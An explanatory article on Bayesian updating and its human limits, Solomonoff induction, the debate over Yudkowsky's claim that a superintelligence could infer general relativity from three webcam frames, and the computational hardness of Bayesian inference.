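# Human limits in updating beliefs on evidence, and whether greater intelligence would overcome them

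## What it means to update beliefs on evidence

To update a belief is to become more or less confident in it in response to new evidence. Probability theory gives a rule for how far confidence should move, and psychologists have documented people's departures from it since the 1960s. Writers on science and artificial intelligence disagree about what these departures imply. Some argue that people waste most of the information in their data, and that smarter minds would waste much less and so make discoveries much faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, took an extreme version of this view in *That Alien Message*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. "Even Einstein did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently, he wrote.

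The other side replies that data, experiments and institutions limit discovery. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that regulation and clinical trials hold medicine back, and that money for faster pre-clinical research won't fix that. Marinka Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that testing is a bottleneck because each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas a mathematician can check a candidate solution at almost no cost. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, finds both extremes implausible. He grants that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them, but he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner. He suggests asking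 how much greater intelligence helps with each task, and how soon.

### Bayes' rule and the bit of evidence

The usual yardstick for how far evidence ought to move someone is Bayes' rule, which takes its name from Thomas Bayes, whose essay on it appeared in 1763. Take a hypothesis H, a rival R and a piece of evidence E. The prior is the probability a person gives H before taking E into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. For H the rule reads

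P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

and the same formula holds for R. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is often the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the odds form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, a teaching text, also gives:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio, P(E given H) divided by P(E given R), is how many times more probable the evidence E is if hypothesis H is true than if hypothesis R is. Bayesian updating means multiplying the prior odds of H against R by this ratio. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's odds, however striking it looks.

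The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add, and evidence can be measured in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of two, which doubles the odds. A ratio of 8 is three bits, and a ratio of one half is one bit against. Large amounts of evidence turn up in ordinary life. Mark Xu, in *strong evidence is common*, imagines a stranger who asks his name. Before he answers, the odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are, generously, 1 to a million. After he answers, the stranger would readily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". His answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 24 bits, and the stranger updates on it without doing any arithmetic.

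### Why this rule, and what it leaves open

Most of the case for the rule rests on coherence. People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can accept bets that are certain to lose them money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example in which someone is 75 percent confident in a claim and 30 percent confident in its denial. Betting in line with her confidence, she will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and collects exactly $100, so she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

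David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument from beliefs at one moment to changes of belief. For example, a man thinks E is as likely as not and that H would be 80 percent probable given E, but on seeing E he will move only to 60 percent. A bookmaker who knows this sells him a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if H is true, with a full refund if E does not happen. She also takes his $10 even-money bet that E will happen. If E happens, she buys the ticket back for $60, which he now considers fair, so he loses $20 on the ticket and wins $10 on the bet. If E does not happen, he gets his refund and loses the $10 bet. He loses $10 either way, only because he updates less than he himself thinks the evidence warrants.

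A person who hates gambling can avoid these losses by refusing to bet, and some philosophers doubt that losing money is the right kind of reason to call a belief irrational. Other arguments measure accuracy instead. A truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. Confidence levels of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation score 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Levels of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to one as they should, are more accurate in both cases, scoring 0.15125 and 1.05125.

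None of this determines which prior a person should start with. After seeing a hundred black ravens and no others, a coherent person may become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending on their prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add constraints, such as spreading belief evenly over possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Solomonoff induction, an ideal that cannot be computed, gives simpler hypotheses higher prior probabilities. An experimenter can tell laboratory subjects what prior to use, but working scientists aren't given one, so the claim that they "should have known" something sooner rests partly on a guess about what prior they should have had.

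The rule also applies only to hypotheses someone has already thought of. If a person gives two theories odds of 1 to 2 and then thinks of a third, they can keep the old ratio and write the new odds as 1 to 2 to x, but the rule doesn't determine x. If x is 3, the probability of the first theory drops from one third to one sixth without any new observation.

The ideal also requires infinitely precise probabilities and certainty about every logical truth, including theorems nobody has proved. Everyone trivially falls short of that, as would any mind anyone could build, so the interesting question is how far short they fall and at which step.

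### A theory that starts at 1 to 1,000

Suppose a theory starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and independent results come in, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. "Independent" means that if we already knew which theory was true, one result would not help us predict the next. Ten copies of the same measurement are not independent, so they count as one result.

| Results so far | Odds for the theory | Probability |
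|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 15 | about 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | about 1,049 to 1 | 99.9% |

Suppose a pool contains one correct theory and 1,000 wrong ones. The correct theory passes every test, while a wrong one passes each test half the time, so each pass is one bit of evidence. After ten tests, about one wrong theory remains alongside the correct one, so a theory that has passed them all has about a 50% chance of being right. Passing ten more makes it almost certain. Narrowing many hypotheses down to a few that include the right one can therefore take as much evidence as then becoming sure which is right.

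Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* uses the example of a lottery with about 131 million possible tickets. It takes about 27 bits of evidence to bring the winning ticket up to even odds, and 34 bits are enough for 99 percent confidence, so roughly four fifths of the evidence is needed just to reach even odds.

An unbroken run of favourable results is a simplifying assumption. Suppose instead that each test comes out positive 80 percent of the time if the theory is true and 40 percent if it is false. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2, as before, but a negative one has a ratio of one third. A true theory then gains a little under half a bit of evidence per test on average, and reaching even odds takes around 21 tests rather than ten.

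In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argued from this arithmetic that picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so a scientist who hits on the correct one must already have had at least that much evidence, and probably enough to be confident before any further test. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment beneath the essay that most theorists who think they are right are wrong, and that Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Hanson's objection has force, because if a thousand theorists each picked one of a thousand theories at random, on average one of them would be right with no evidence at all, and that is the one people would remember. A method needs the full number of bits to find true theories reliably. A lucky guesser can do without them, but then other people have to gather the evidence later, in the experiments that rule out everyone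 else's guesses.

### Four ways to fall short

The most studied failure is a consistent bias in the size of updates. In the 1968 paper *Conservatism in human information processing*, Ward Edwards reported that people revise their opinions in an orderly way but by too little, needing two to five observations to move as far as one should have moved them. In the example above, a person who needed two results for every bit would put the odds at 32 to 1,000 after ten results, when they should be about even. At five results per bit, she would put them at only 4 to 1,000. Psychologists call this underinference, or conservatism, and estimate it by regressing people's answers on the correct ones. Edwards thought people interpreted each datum correctly but made mistakes in combining them. People can also update too far for the evidence, which is called overinference, or give the prior odds too little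 weight, which is called base-rate neglect. Someone who ignored the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 altogether would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 after the first ten results, when they should be about even.

Inference noise is random error in combining evidence, with no consistent direction. Suppose a person judges each result to be worth one bit of evidence on average, with a typical error of one bit. Over ten results, these errors add up to about 3.2 bits, enough to make the final odds too high or too low by a factor of nine. Averaging the log-odds of a hundred such people would shrink the error to about a third of a bit, if their errors were independent. If all hundred updated half as much as they should, averaging would not correct this, because they would all err in the same direction.

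Data cannot raise the odds of an explanation nobody has thought of, so a person can weigh every known explanation perfectly and still miss the truth. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes. By his account, it had been known since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realise what it could do. Part of that delay was laboratory work, because biologists did not show experimentally that the system protects bacteria until 2007. The missing idea accounts for the rest, but how much that was is unknown.

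People can also learn slowly because they choose inefficient tests. A researcher with 1,000 equally likely candidates, and a test that works on any group of them, can find the right one in about ten tests by halving the pool each time. Checking candidates one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, even if the researcher interprets every result correctly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this point in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that a better thinker would more often find the answer in old observations, find a quicker test, or run many cruder tests at once and separate their effects afterwards. Their examples don't establish how often such shortcuts exist, which is an empirical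 question.

Some of these failures can be fixed without greater intelligence. When the likelihood ratios are known, a pocket calculator removes both the bias and the noise. But a calculator can't supply a missing hypothesis or design a cleverer experiment, and in real research even the ratios are usually a matter of judgment. The case for a great speed-up in science therefore seems to depend more on better hypotheses and experiments than on correcting the arithmetic errors that psychologists have measured most carefully.

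### Three separate questions

Arguments about intelligence and discovery often run together three things that need different evidence.

Laboratory experiments can test fairly directly whether people fall short of what their evidence supports, because the experimenter chooses the odds and knows the right answer. The history of science offers a rougher test, in cases where enough evidence for a discovery went unused for years. Hindsight can mislead in these cases, because the correct hypothesis looks much easier to pick out once it is known.

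Even if people fall short in updating their beliefs on evidence, more capable minds might not do better. A bias might have little to do with ability, so that clever people share it, or the shortfall might come from the amount of computation that good inference takes, which would burden any reasoner. Comparisons between people of different ability and between weaker and stronger AI systems provide some evidence, but neither group includes the far more capable minds that the argument is about.

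How much greater intelligence would speed up science depends partly on the steps it leaves unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves offer an analogy. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, making the trip two and a half times as fast. Even with an infinitely fast car, the trip would still take an hour, because the time in the shop is a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), applies the same logic to research. In its model, the gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. The same increase in machine intelligence therefore need not speed up the development of cancer drugs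 as much as that of software.

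## Theory: how much a body of data could reveal

Yudkowsky judged that Einstein fell far short of using evidence efficiently, by comparison with an ideal reasoner that considers every computable explanation and updates perfectly on all its data. Mathematicians have defined such a reasoner and proved limits on its mistakes. It is harder to say whether it would arrive at general relativity from three frames of video, as Yudkowsky suggested, or what its abilities imply about minds that could exist.

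### The halving limit

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky accepts that data can reveal only a limited amount. He writes that each additional bit "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half" of the remaining probability. A bit here is a 0 or a 1 in a file, not a unit of evidence.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next digit outright, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 hold a share p of the probability. The reasoner then expects a 1 with probability p. If a 1 comes, the hypotheses that predicted a 0 drop out and take a share 1 − p with them. If a 0 comes, a share p goes. The expected loss is

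p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half, and then equals one half. A surprising digit can remove far more. If p is 0.99 and a 0 arrives, 99 percent of the probability goes at once, but the reasoner expects that only one time in a hundred, and the average loss is about 2 percent.

This ceiling is very high for any ordinary file. A file of four million binary digits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^4,000,000. But Yudkowsky also grants that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a digit provides no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible, so even an enormous file can be useless for a particular question.

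### Solomonoff induction, step by step

The halving limit takes a set of hypotheses and a prior for granted. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a way to supply both. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, tied the prior probability of a sequence to the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. The procedure now called Solomonoff induction goes like this:

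1. Write everything observed so far as one string of 0s and 1s.
2. Treat every program the machine can run as a hypothesis about where the string comes from. Give a program of length L the weight 2^−L, which is the chance of typing it by tossing a coin for each digit.
3. Run all the programs, and discard each one whose output does not begin with the observed string.
4. Predict the next digit from the weight that survives. If programs that continue with a 1 hold 90 percent of it, the probability of a 1 is 90 percent.

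*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) writes the surviving weight for a string x as

M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

counting each program without any padding at its end. The probability that the next digit is a, given x, is M(xa) / M(x). This is Bayesian updating in which every likelihood is either 1 or 0.

For example, suppose the string so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 digits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 15 digits long and prints 01 four times, then 1s forever. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight, so the reasoner expects a 0 next with probability 32/33, or 97 percent. A 0 would rule out the longer program. The same method can handle chance, because the weights of programs that disagree about the next digit give a probability for it.

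This procedure avoids the problem of explanations nobody has thought of, because its list includes every computable explanation from the start. The list also includes programs that store the data and print it back. These are usually much longer than the shortest description of the data, so they get very little weight when a compact law could also produce the data.

### A limit on mistakes

If a program of length L generates the data, the ideal reasoner, which always predicts the more probable digit, makes only finitely many mistakes over an infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of 2 ln 2 × L mistakes, or about 1.4 times the length of the program.

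A simple argument gives an even tighter limit of L mistakes. The true program starts with weight 2^−L and is never eliminated. Whenever the reasoner predicts the wrong digit, programs that failed to predict the right one hold at least half of the remaining weight, and they are all eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after more than L mistakes it would be smaller than the weight of the true program alone, which is impossible. A reasoner watching a world that runs on a 1,000-digit program therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it watches.

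*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) reports a similar result, which Solomonoff proved in 1978, for worlds with real chance in them. The squared differences between the reasoner's probability for each digit and the true one have an expected total of at most K × (ln 2) / 2, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that the guarantee would hold even if an adversary had picked the world's program to make prediction hard, provided the reasoner could observe for long enough.

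These results are strong, but they only cover prediction. If two programs agree on all the data, more of the same data won't change their relative weights, and the reasoner can predict perfectly without knowing which program is right. The results also limit how many mistakes the reasoner will make, but not when they will happen.

The choice of machine matters a lot when there is little data. A program may be short on one universal machine and long on another, much as a task may take one line in one programming language and fifty in another. The difference is never more than the length of a program that translates between the two machines, which hardly matters over a long enough sequence. Over three frames of video it may matter a great deal, because changing the difference in length between two theories by only 100 binary digits changes their relative weights by a factor of about 10^30. *A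 Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls machines with extreme built-in biases unnatural, but concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that reasoners who start with different machines will converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that no computer can carry out the induction exactly, and defenders usually reply that computers can approximate it. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. A real machine that imitated the ideal might therefore keep the arbitrary starting point without the guarantee that more data will eventually remove its influence.

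### A message of four million bits

Yudkowsky's essay uses a story to argue that people are far from this ideal. In the story's world, the average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record the changes as binary digits. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits, the changes stop.

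The message is plainly redundant. The first two groups of 32 digits differ in only 7 places, and the message begins roughly repeating itself at digit 16,385. Analysts therefore lay it out as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 digits in each cell. Neighboring cells are more alike within a row than within a column, which is odd for an ordinary flat picture.

After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. The researchers sensibly guard against fitting theories to noise by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224.

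A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 digits already fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space, and they look nothing like the next step predicted by the leading automaton theories. Physicists work out equations for these movements. Ten years later, a third grid provides information about acceleration, and the physicists have to make a major change to their theory. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

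The story is not evidence that real people could do the same, since Yudkowsky decided both what the grids contained and that the physicists would succeed. But three snapshots can rule out many theories for someone willing to think about them for decades, because two positions give a velocity and three give an acceleration. The fictional physicists are also lucky that the forces they want to understand move things far enough to show up on the grid.

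### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky then claims that, in our own universe, a "Bayesian superintelligence" connected to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass and energy curve space and time. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", he writes, "but still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

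It is unclear how strong this claim is. In Solomonoff induction, any computable version of general relativity has some weight before the camera records anything. If that counts as being under consideration, the claim is true regardless of what the camera shows. The frames of the apple would matter only if they moved the theory from an infinite list of hypotheses to a fairly short one.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long reply arguing against a stronger claim. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decently high likelihood after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky might only have meant that the machine would think up the equations, but reads phrases such as "dominant hypothesis" as implying that it would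 deduce them from the images. Yudkowsky's wording does suggest that Newtonian mechanics would rank high, but he gives no probability for general relativity. Someone can therefore accept most of titotal's objections and still hold that general relativity would be somewhere on the list.

titotal agrees that the first few images would teach the machine a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre shift more than markings near its edge, and some vanish on one side as others appear on the other. A machine could infer from this that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that the speed of the fall changes. After that, the returns shrink quickly, because successive frames are so strongly correlated. Once twenty frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. titotal compares this to photographing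 a pitch-dark room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a toy one.

### What a webcam could register

Newton's theory holds that every mass attracts every other, so a natural place to look for evidence of this attraction is between two apples in the same picture. titotal works through this example but gets some of the figures wrong. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. Each therefore accelerates at 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared, roughly ten times titotal's figure. Alone in empty space, they would collide after a little over a day, rather than the five days titotal gives. In ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, rather than a tenth of a nanometre.

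The corrections do not rescue the apples as a test of gravity. At 30 frames per second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second. If the picture shows a scene about a metre high, each pixel covers about a millimetre. The effects that would help to identify a theory of gravity are far smaller than that:

| What happens over three frames | Distance |
|---|---|
| An apple falls from rest | 2.2 centimetres |
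| Extra fall because gravity gets stronger closer to the Earth | about 2 × 10^−11 metres |
| Difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the fall | about 1.5 × 10^−11 metres |
| Each of two apples moves towards the other | about 6 × 10^−14 metres |

The last distance is less than a thousandth of the width of a hydrogen atom. The fall itself is easy to see, but if the camera locates the apple to within a millimetre in each of the three frames, the acceleration is still uncertain by about 20 percent.

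More video would not solve the problem, titotal argues, because the footage doesn't isolate gravity from other effects. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the attraction between the two apples. Averaging over a huge number of recordings could at best remove the effect of random wind. A pair of apples also changes the flow of air around them, perhaps in a way that pushes them together, and averaging wouldn't separate that push from gravity. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in the 1790s, but in a laboratory, with lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance that twisted when the balls attracted its weights, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The grass wouldn't help either, in titotal's view, since its shape depends on its density and internal structure, which the camera can't measure.

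Explanations simpler than Newton's also fit what the camera does record. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might naturally accelerate downwards, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. The two apples in the picture fall side by side and show no sign of attracting each other, which would look like mild evidence against Newton's law to a mind that had never heard of planets.

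The likelihood ratio between Newton's theory and Einstein's for the three frames is practically 1, so the frames barely change the odds. The apple's motion therefore could not confirm general relativity, but Yudkowsky's weaker claim survives because it can rest on the prior. If general relativity is a short enough program, it could be almost as probable as Newton's theory without any observation in its favour. Astronomers eventually told the two theories apart using effects that a webcam pointed at an apple does not record, such as the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree) as it grazes the Sun.

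### Short laws and large images

Readers who defended Yudkowsky replied that titotal was imagining a clever student solving a mechanics problem. An ideal reasoner would try to explain every pixel, including the shading on the apple, the refraction in any water drops and the bend of the grass. The laws of physics are also short compared with an image. Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guessed that a program for gravity and the standard model of particle physics would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and perhaps only a tenth of that in its shortest form. An uncompressed high-definition image holds about six million bytes, about 300 times the longer estimate.

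But the ideal reasoner keeps only programs that reproduce the data, and the laws of physics alone do not produce a picture of an apple. The program must also specify a camera, how it turns light into numbers, a planet with apples where the camera stands, and what is in front of the lens. Critics of the falling-apple claim argue that these additions would be far longer than the laws. The ideal reasoner might therefore prefer a world with more complicated laws and a simpler connection between those laws and the image.

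Hutter's paper offers a way to do the accounting. He scores a theory by the total of three lengths, in bits, and the lowest total wins:

length of the laws + length of the observer's description + |log₂ P(observations)|

The last term measures how much the theory leaves to chance, since P is the probability the theory gives to what the observer saw. Hutter estimates that locating the observer takes about 111 bits, far fewer than an image takes. About 75 bits pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 pick out the Earth among the planets, and 33 pick out one person among seven billion. Describing the camera takes more bits, although he gives no figure. He also says that quantum randomness adds "huge additive constants" to the score of any modern theory, because the laws don't determine which of many possible histories took place. They don't fix, for example, the markings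 on this apple or the position of each blade of grass.

A shallower program would also have to specify most of those details. It might contain nothing about atoms and just draw coloured shapes, apply some rules of light and shade, and move the apple down at a constant acceleration. A program based on real physics might be 160,000 bits longer. Three uncompressed frames hold about 150 million bits, so real physics would give the shorter total description if it saved just over 160,000 bits in describing the pixels, a little over a tenth of one percent of the file. It may not save that much, because much of the file may be sensor noise that no theory can predict, and the shallow program may already capture nearly all the regularity that a webcam can record. Nobody seems to have done the calculation, and without it neither side can claim to know how the ideal reasoner would rank the theories.

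Even if real physics did win, that would not single out Einstein's account of gravity, because Newton's fits the same pixels. Some defenders suggest that the machine could work out the laws of light from the colours and reflections, and that relativity would then be the natural next step. titotal doubts that the images contain enough information for this. The machine might notice that red, green and blue light bend differently in the lens, but a webcam records only the total brightness in three broad bands, which reveals little about the underlying spectrum.

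titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in the post's own illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. So convincing pictures of apples can exist without those laws in the program that draws them. The example is weaker than it looks, because the artists copied real apples and real grass, and their pictures may still carry traces of the physics that shaped the originals. It does show that a machine with only a few images would have to take seriously the possibility that someone had drawn them.

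### How much room there is above human performance

Yudkowsky is right that the existence of a limit does not mean humans are near it. He compares this mistake to wearing a flame-retardant suit for protection against a supernova because its power output is bounded. The mathematics does not show that Einstein, or even the whole scientific community, came close to learning as much as anyone could from their data.

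However, how much better than people the ideal reasoner could do depends on the question. A person can predict where the apple will be in the next frame using school physics, and measurement error would keep the ideal reasoner from doing much better. It might learn much more than a person about the lens, the lighting or the apple's surface, all of which affect many pixels. But it could learn almost nothing from the apple's motion about whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because that leaves no detectable trace in the frames. The size of the file sets the same upper limit on what could be learned about each of these questions, but for some of them the actual limit is close to zero.

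The ideal is also a poor guide to what a real machine would achieve, even apart from the computation it would require. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to using its sensory information efficiently. If both Einstein and the machine fall very far short of the ideal, we can't infer from that how far apart they are from each other.

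titotal, for their part, accepts that an AI given the same information could have worked out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did, but not without the experiments. They also accept that no real AI would be as starved of data as the one in the example. It could start with centuries of measurements from instruments that people built to isolate one effect at a time. How much it could add by thought alone would depend on how many unanswered questions have left detectable traces in those records, and Solomonoff's theorems don't provide that number.

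## Theory: what ideal inference would cost to compute

Evidence can be enough to settle a question and still be useless to anyone without the computing power to work out the answer. A table of distances between 200 cities determines the shortest round trip through all of them, so further observation would not help. There are about 10^372 possible round trips, and nobody could find the shortest by checking each one. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only by assuming unlimited computation, which no physical mind has.

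### From ten variables to a hundred

Suppose a doctor wants to reason about 50 yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as diseases, symptoms and test results. The most direct way to apply Bayes' rule is to list every combination of the 50 answers and give each one a probability. When a test result comes in, she strikes out the combinations that conflict with it and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. To find how likely a given disease is, she adds up the probabilities of the combinations that include it. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2^n combinations, or joint states, so 50 variables give about 10^15.

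| Yes-or-no variables | Joint states | Time at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | about 10^9 | one second |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Each extra variable doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more variables in the same time.

Most facts depend directly on only a few others, and a Bayesian network takes advantage of this. It is a diagram with arrows into each variable from the ones that directly influence it, plus a table of that variable's probabilities for each combination of their values. If no variable has more than three direct influences, 50 variables need at most 400 numbers instead of 10^15. Some networks also shorten the arithmetic. If the 50 variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before, it takes about 200 multiplications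 to calculate the last variable's probability from the first's. The arithmetic grows when many lines of influence cross and rejoin, because the reasoner then has to keep track of combinations again.

### What Cooper, Dagum and Luby proved

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one is slow. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, whereas the doctor's list doubles with every variable. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

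The proof works because a network can encode a logic puzzle, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. For example, a puzzle about three tossed coins, A, B and C, might require that A or B lands heads, that C lands heads if A does, and that B and C do not both land heads. Two of the eight possible outcomes meet all three conditions, so the probability of solving the puzzle by chance is one quarter. If the puzzle had no solution, that probability would be zero, so anyone who can compute it can tell whether a solution exists. A network can encode a puzzle with thousands of coins and conditions in the same way, and a quick method for all such puzzles would solve every problem in NP quickly.

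Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, whether the answer must be within a fixed distance of the true probability or within a fixed factor of it. In the second case, if the true probability is zero, the answer must also be zero, so even a very rough answer would show whether the puzzle has a solution.

If an estimate only has to fall within a fixed distance of the true probability, the difficulty comes from conditioning on evidence. Suppose a reasoner learns that 50 coins have met every condition of their puzzle, and wants to know how likely it is that the first one landed heads. They could simulate the tosses many times and keep the runs that meet the conditions. If only one combination of heads and tails meets them, about one run in 10^15 will be usable. Cleverer sampling helps in many networks, but Dagum and Luby showed that no fast randomized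 method can guarantee a good approximation in every network, assuming, as most complexity theorists do, that randomness doesn't make NP problems easy.

Scientists often want the best explanation of their data rather than the probability of one fact. Finding that explanation is no easier in general, according to *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij. Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one nearly as probable, or one whose probability merely exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper responds to cognitive scientists who had assumed that the brain could escape intractability just by approximating.

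### Hard in the worst case

All these theorems concern the worst case. If the usual conjectures are true, every method will be slow on some networks, but those may not be the networks anyone cares about. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points by ruling out enormous families of routes at once.

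Some cases of inference are easy, too. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable if the network is close enough to a tree and each variable has few possible values. Huggins describes a 1997 result by Dagum and Luby that gives a quick approximation for networks without extreme probabilities. The hard cases rely on links that are certain or nearly certain, like the conditions of a logic puzzle. Scientific theories contain many such links, such as conservation laws, so we can't safely assume that research problems are easy cases, though nobody has shown that they are typically hard ones either.

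The theorems also apply to human brains, which rely on mental shortcuts, so they aren't evidence that people reason about as well as anything could. They suggest that a more capable mind would gain most by noticing structure in problems. Noticing structure, where it exists, can reduce 10^15 steps to 200, whereas a thousandfold increase in speed lets a mind handle only ten more variables in a problem with no structure to exploit. How much unnoticed structure remains in open scientific problems is an empirical question that complexity theory can't settle.

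### Can a mind that knows nothing be brilliant?

The 2023 essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* turns this kind of limit into an argument against Yudkowsky's falling apple. Its author, a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Google Brain, uses the term "maximum inference" for everything that follows from a body of data. The author is willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that three frames of video do contain the theory of gravity, but still thinks no superintelligence could get it out of them. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

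1. Inference proceeds in steps, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. Nobody learns to exponentiate before learning to multiply.
2. Any discovery made from scratch therefore takes some minimum number of steps. A mind that seems to skip a few must already have their results in store.
3. Intelligence is largely a stock of such results, which the author calls abstractions. A child who has memorised the one-digit multiplication table can multiply long numbers without repeated addition.
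4. A mind might instead start out inclined towards the right hypotheses. But this inclination, or inductive bias, is itself a form of built-in knowledge, and something had to put it there, such as evolution, a designer or earlier learning.

The author concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible, and that training any AI system must be slow and wasteful, but still believes that people could build a superintelligence by training it on a lot of data.

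Step 2 is close to true by definition, so the argument depends on how many steps there are. The author admits not knowing the number and allows that it might be quite small. The author also moves too easily from claims about computation to claims about data. The argument gives good reason to think that a mind starting from nothing must do a lot of work, but some of that work might be thinking rather than observing.

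One commenter offered AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, as a counterexample. Starting with only the rules, it played against itself on thousands of specialised chips and in about four hours became better than the strongest existing chess program. The essayist replied that millions of games are a lot of processing, which is true, but the processing took only those four hours and used no human games. AlphaZero did have a great advantage over a physicist, because it could use the rules of chess to generate as many accurate games as it needed, whereas a physicist is still trying to find the rules.

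Another commenter pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so whatever knowledge it gives people at birth must be compact. The author objected that a living body is needed to unpack the DNA, but later mostly accepted that the total could be very small. This weakens the claim that a fast learner needs an enormous store of built-in knowledge. But the right gigabyte could still be hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce ours.

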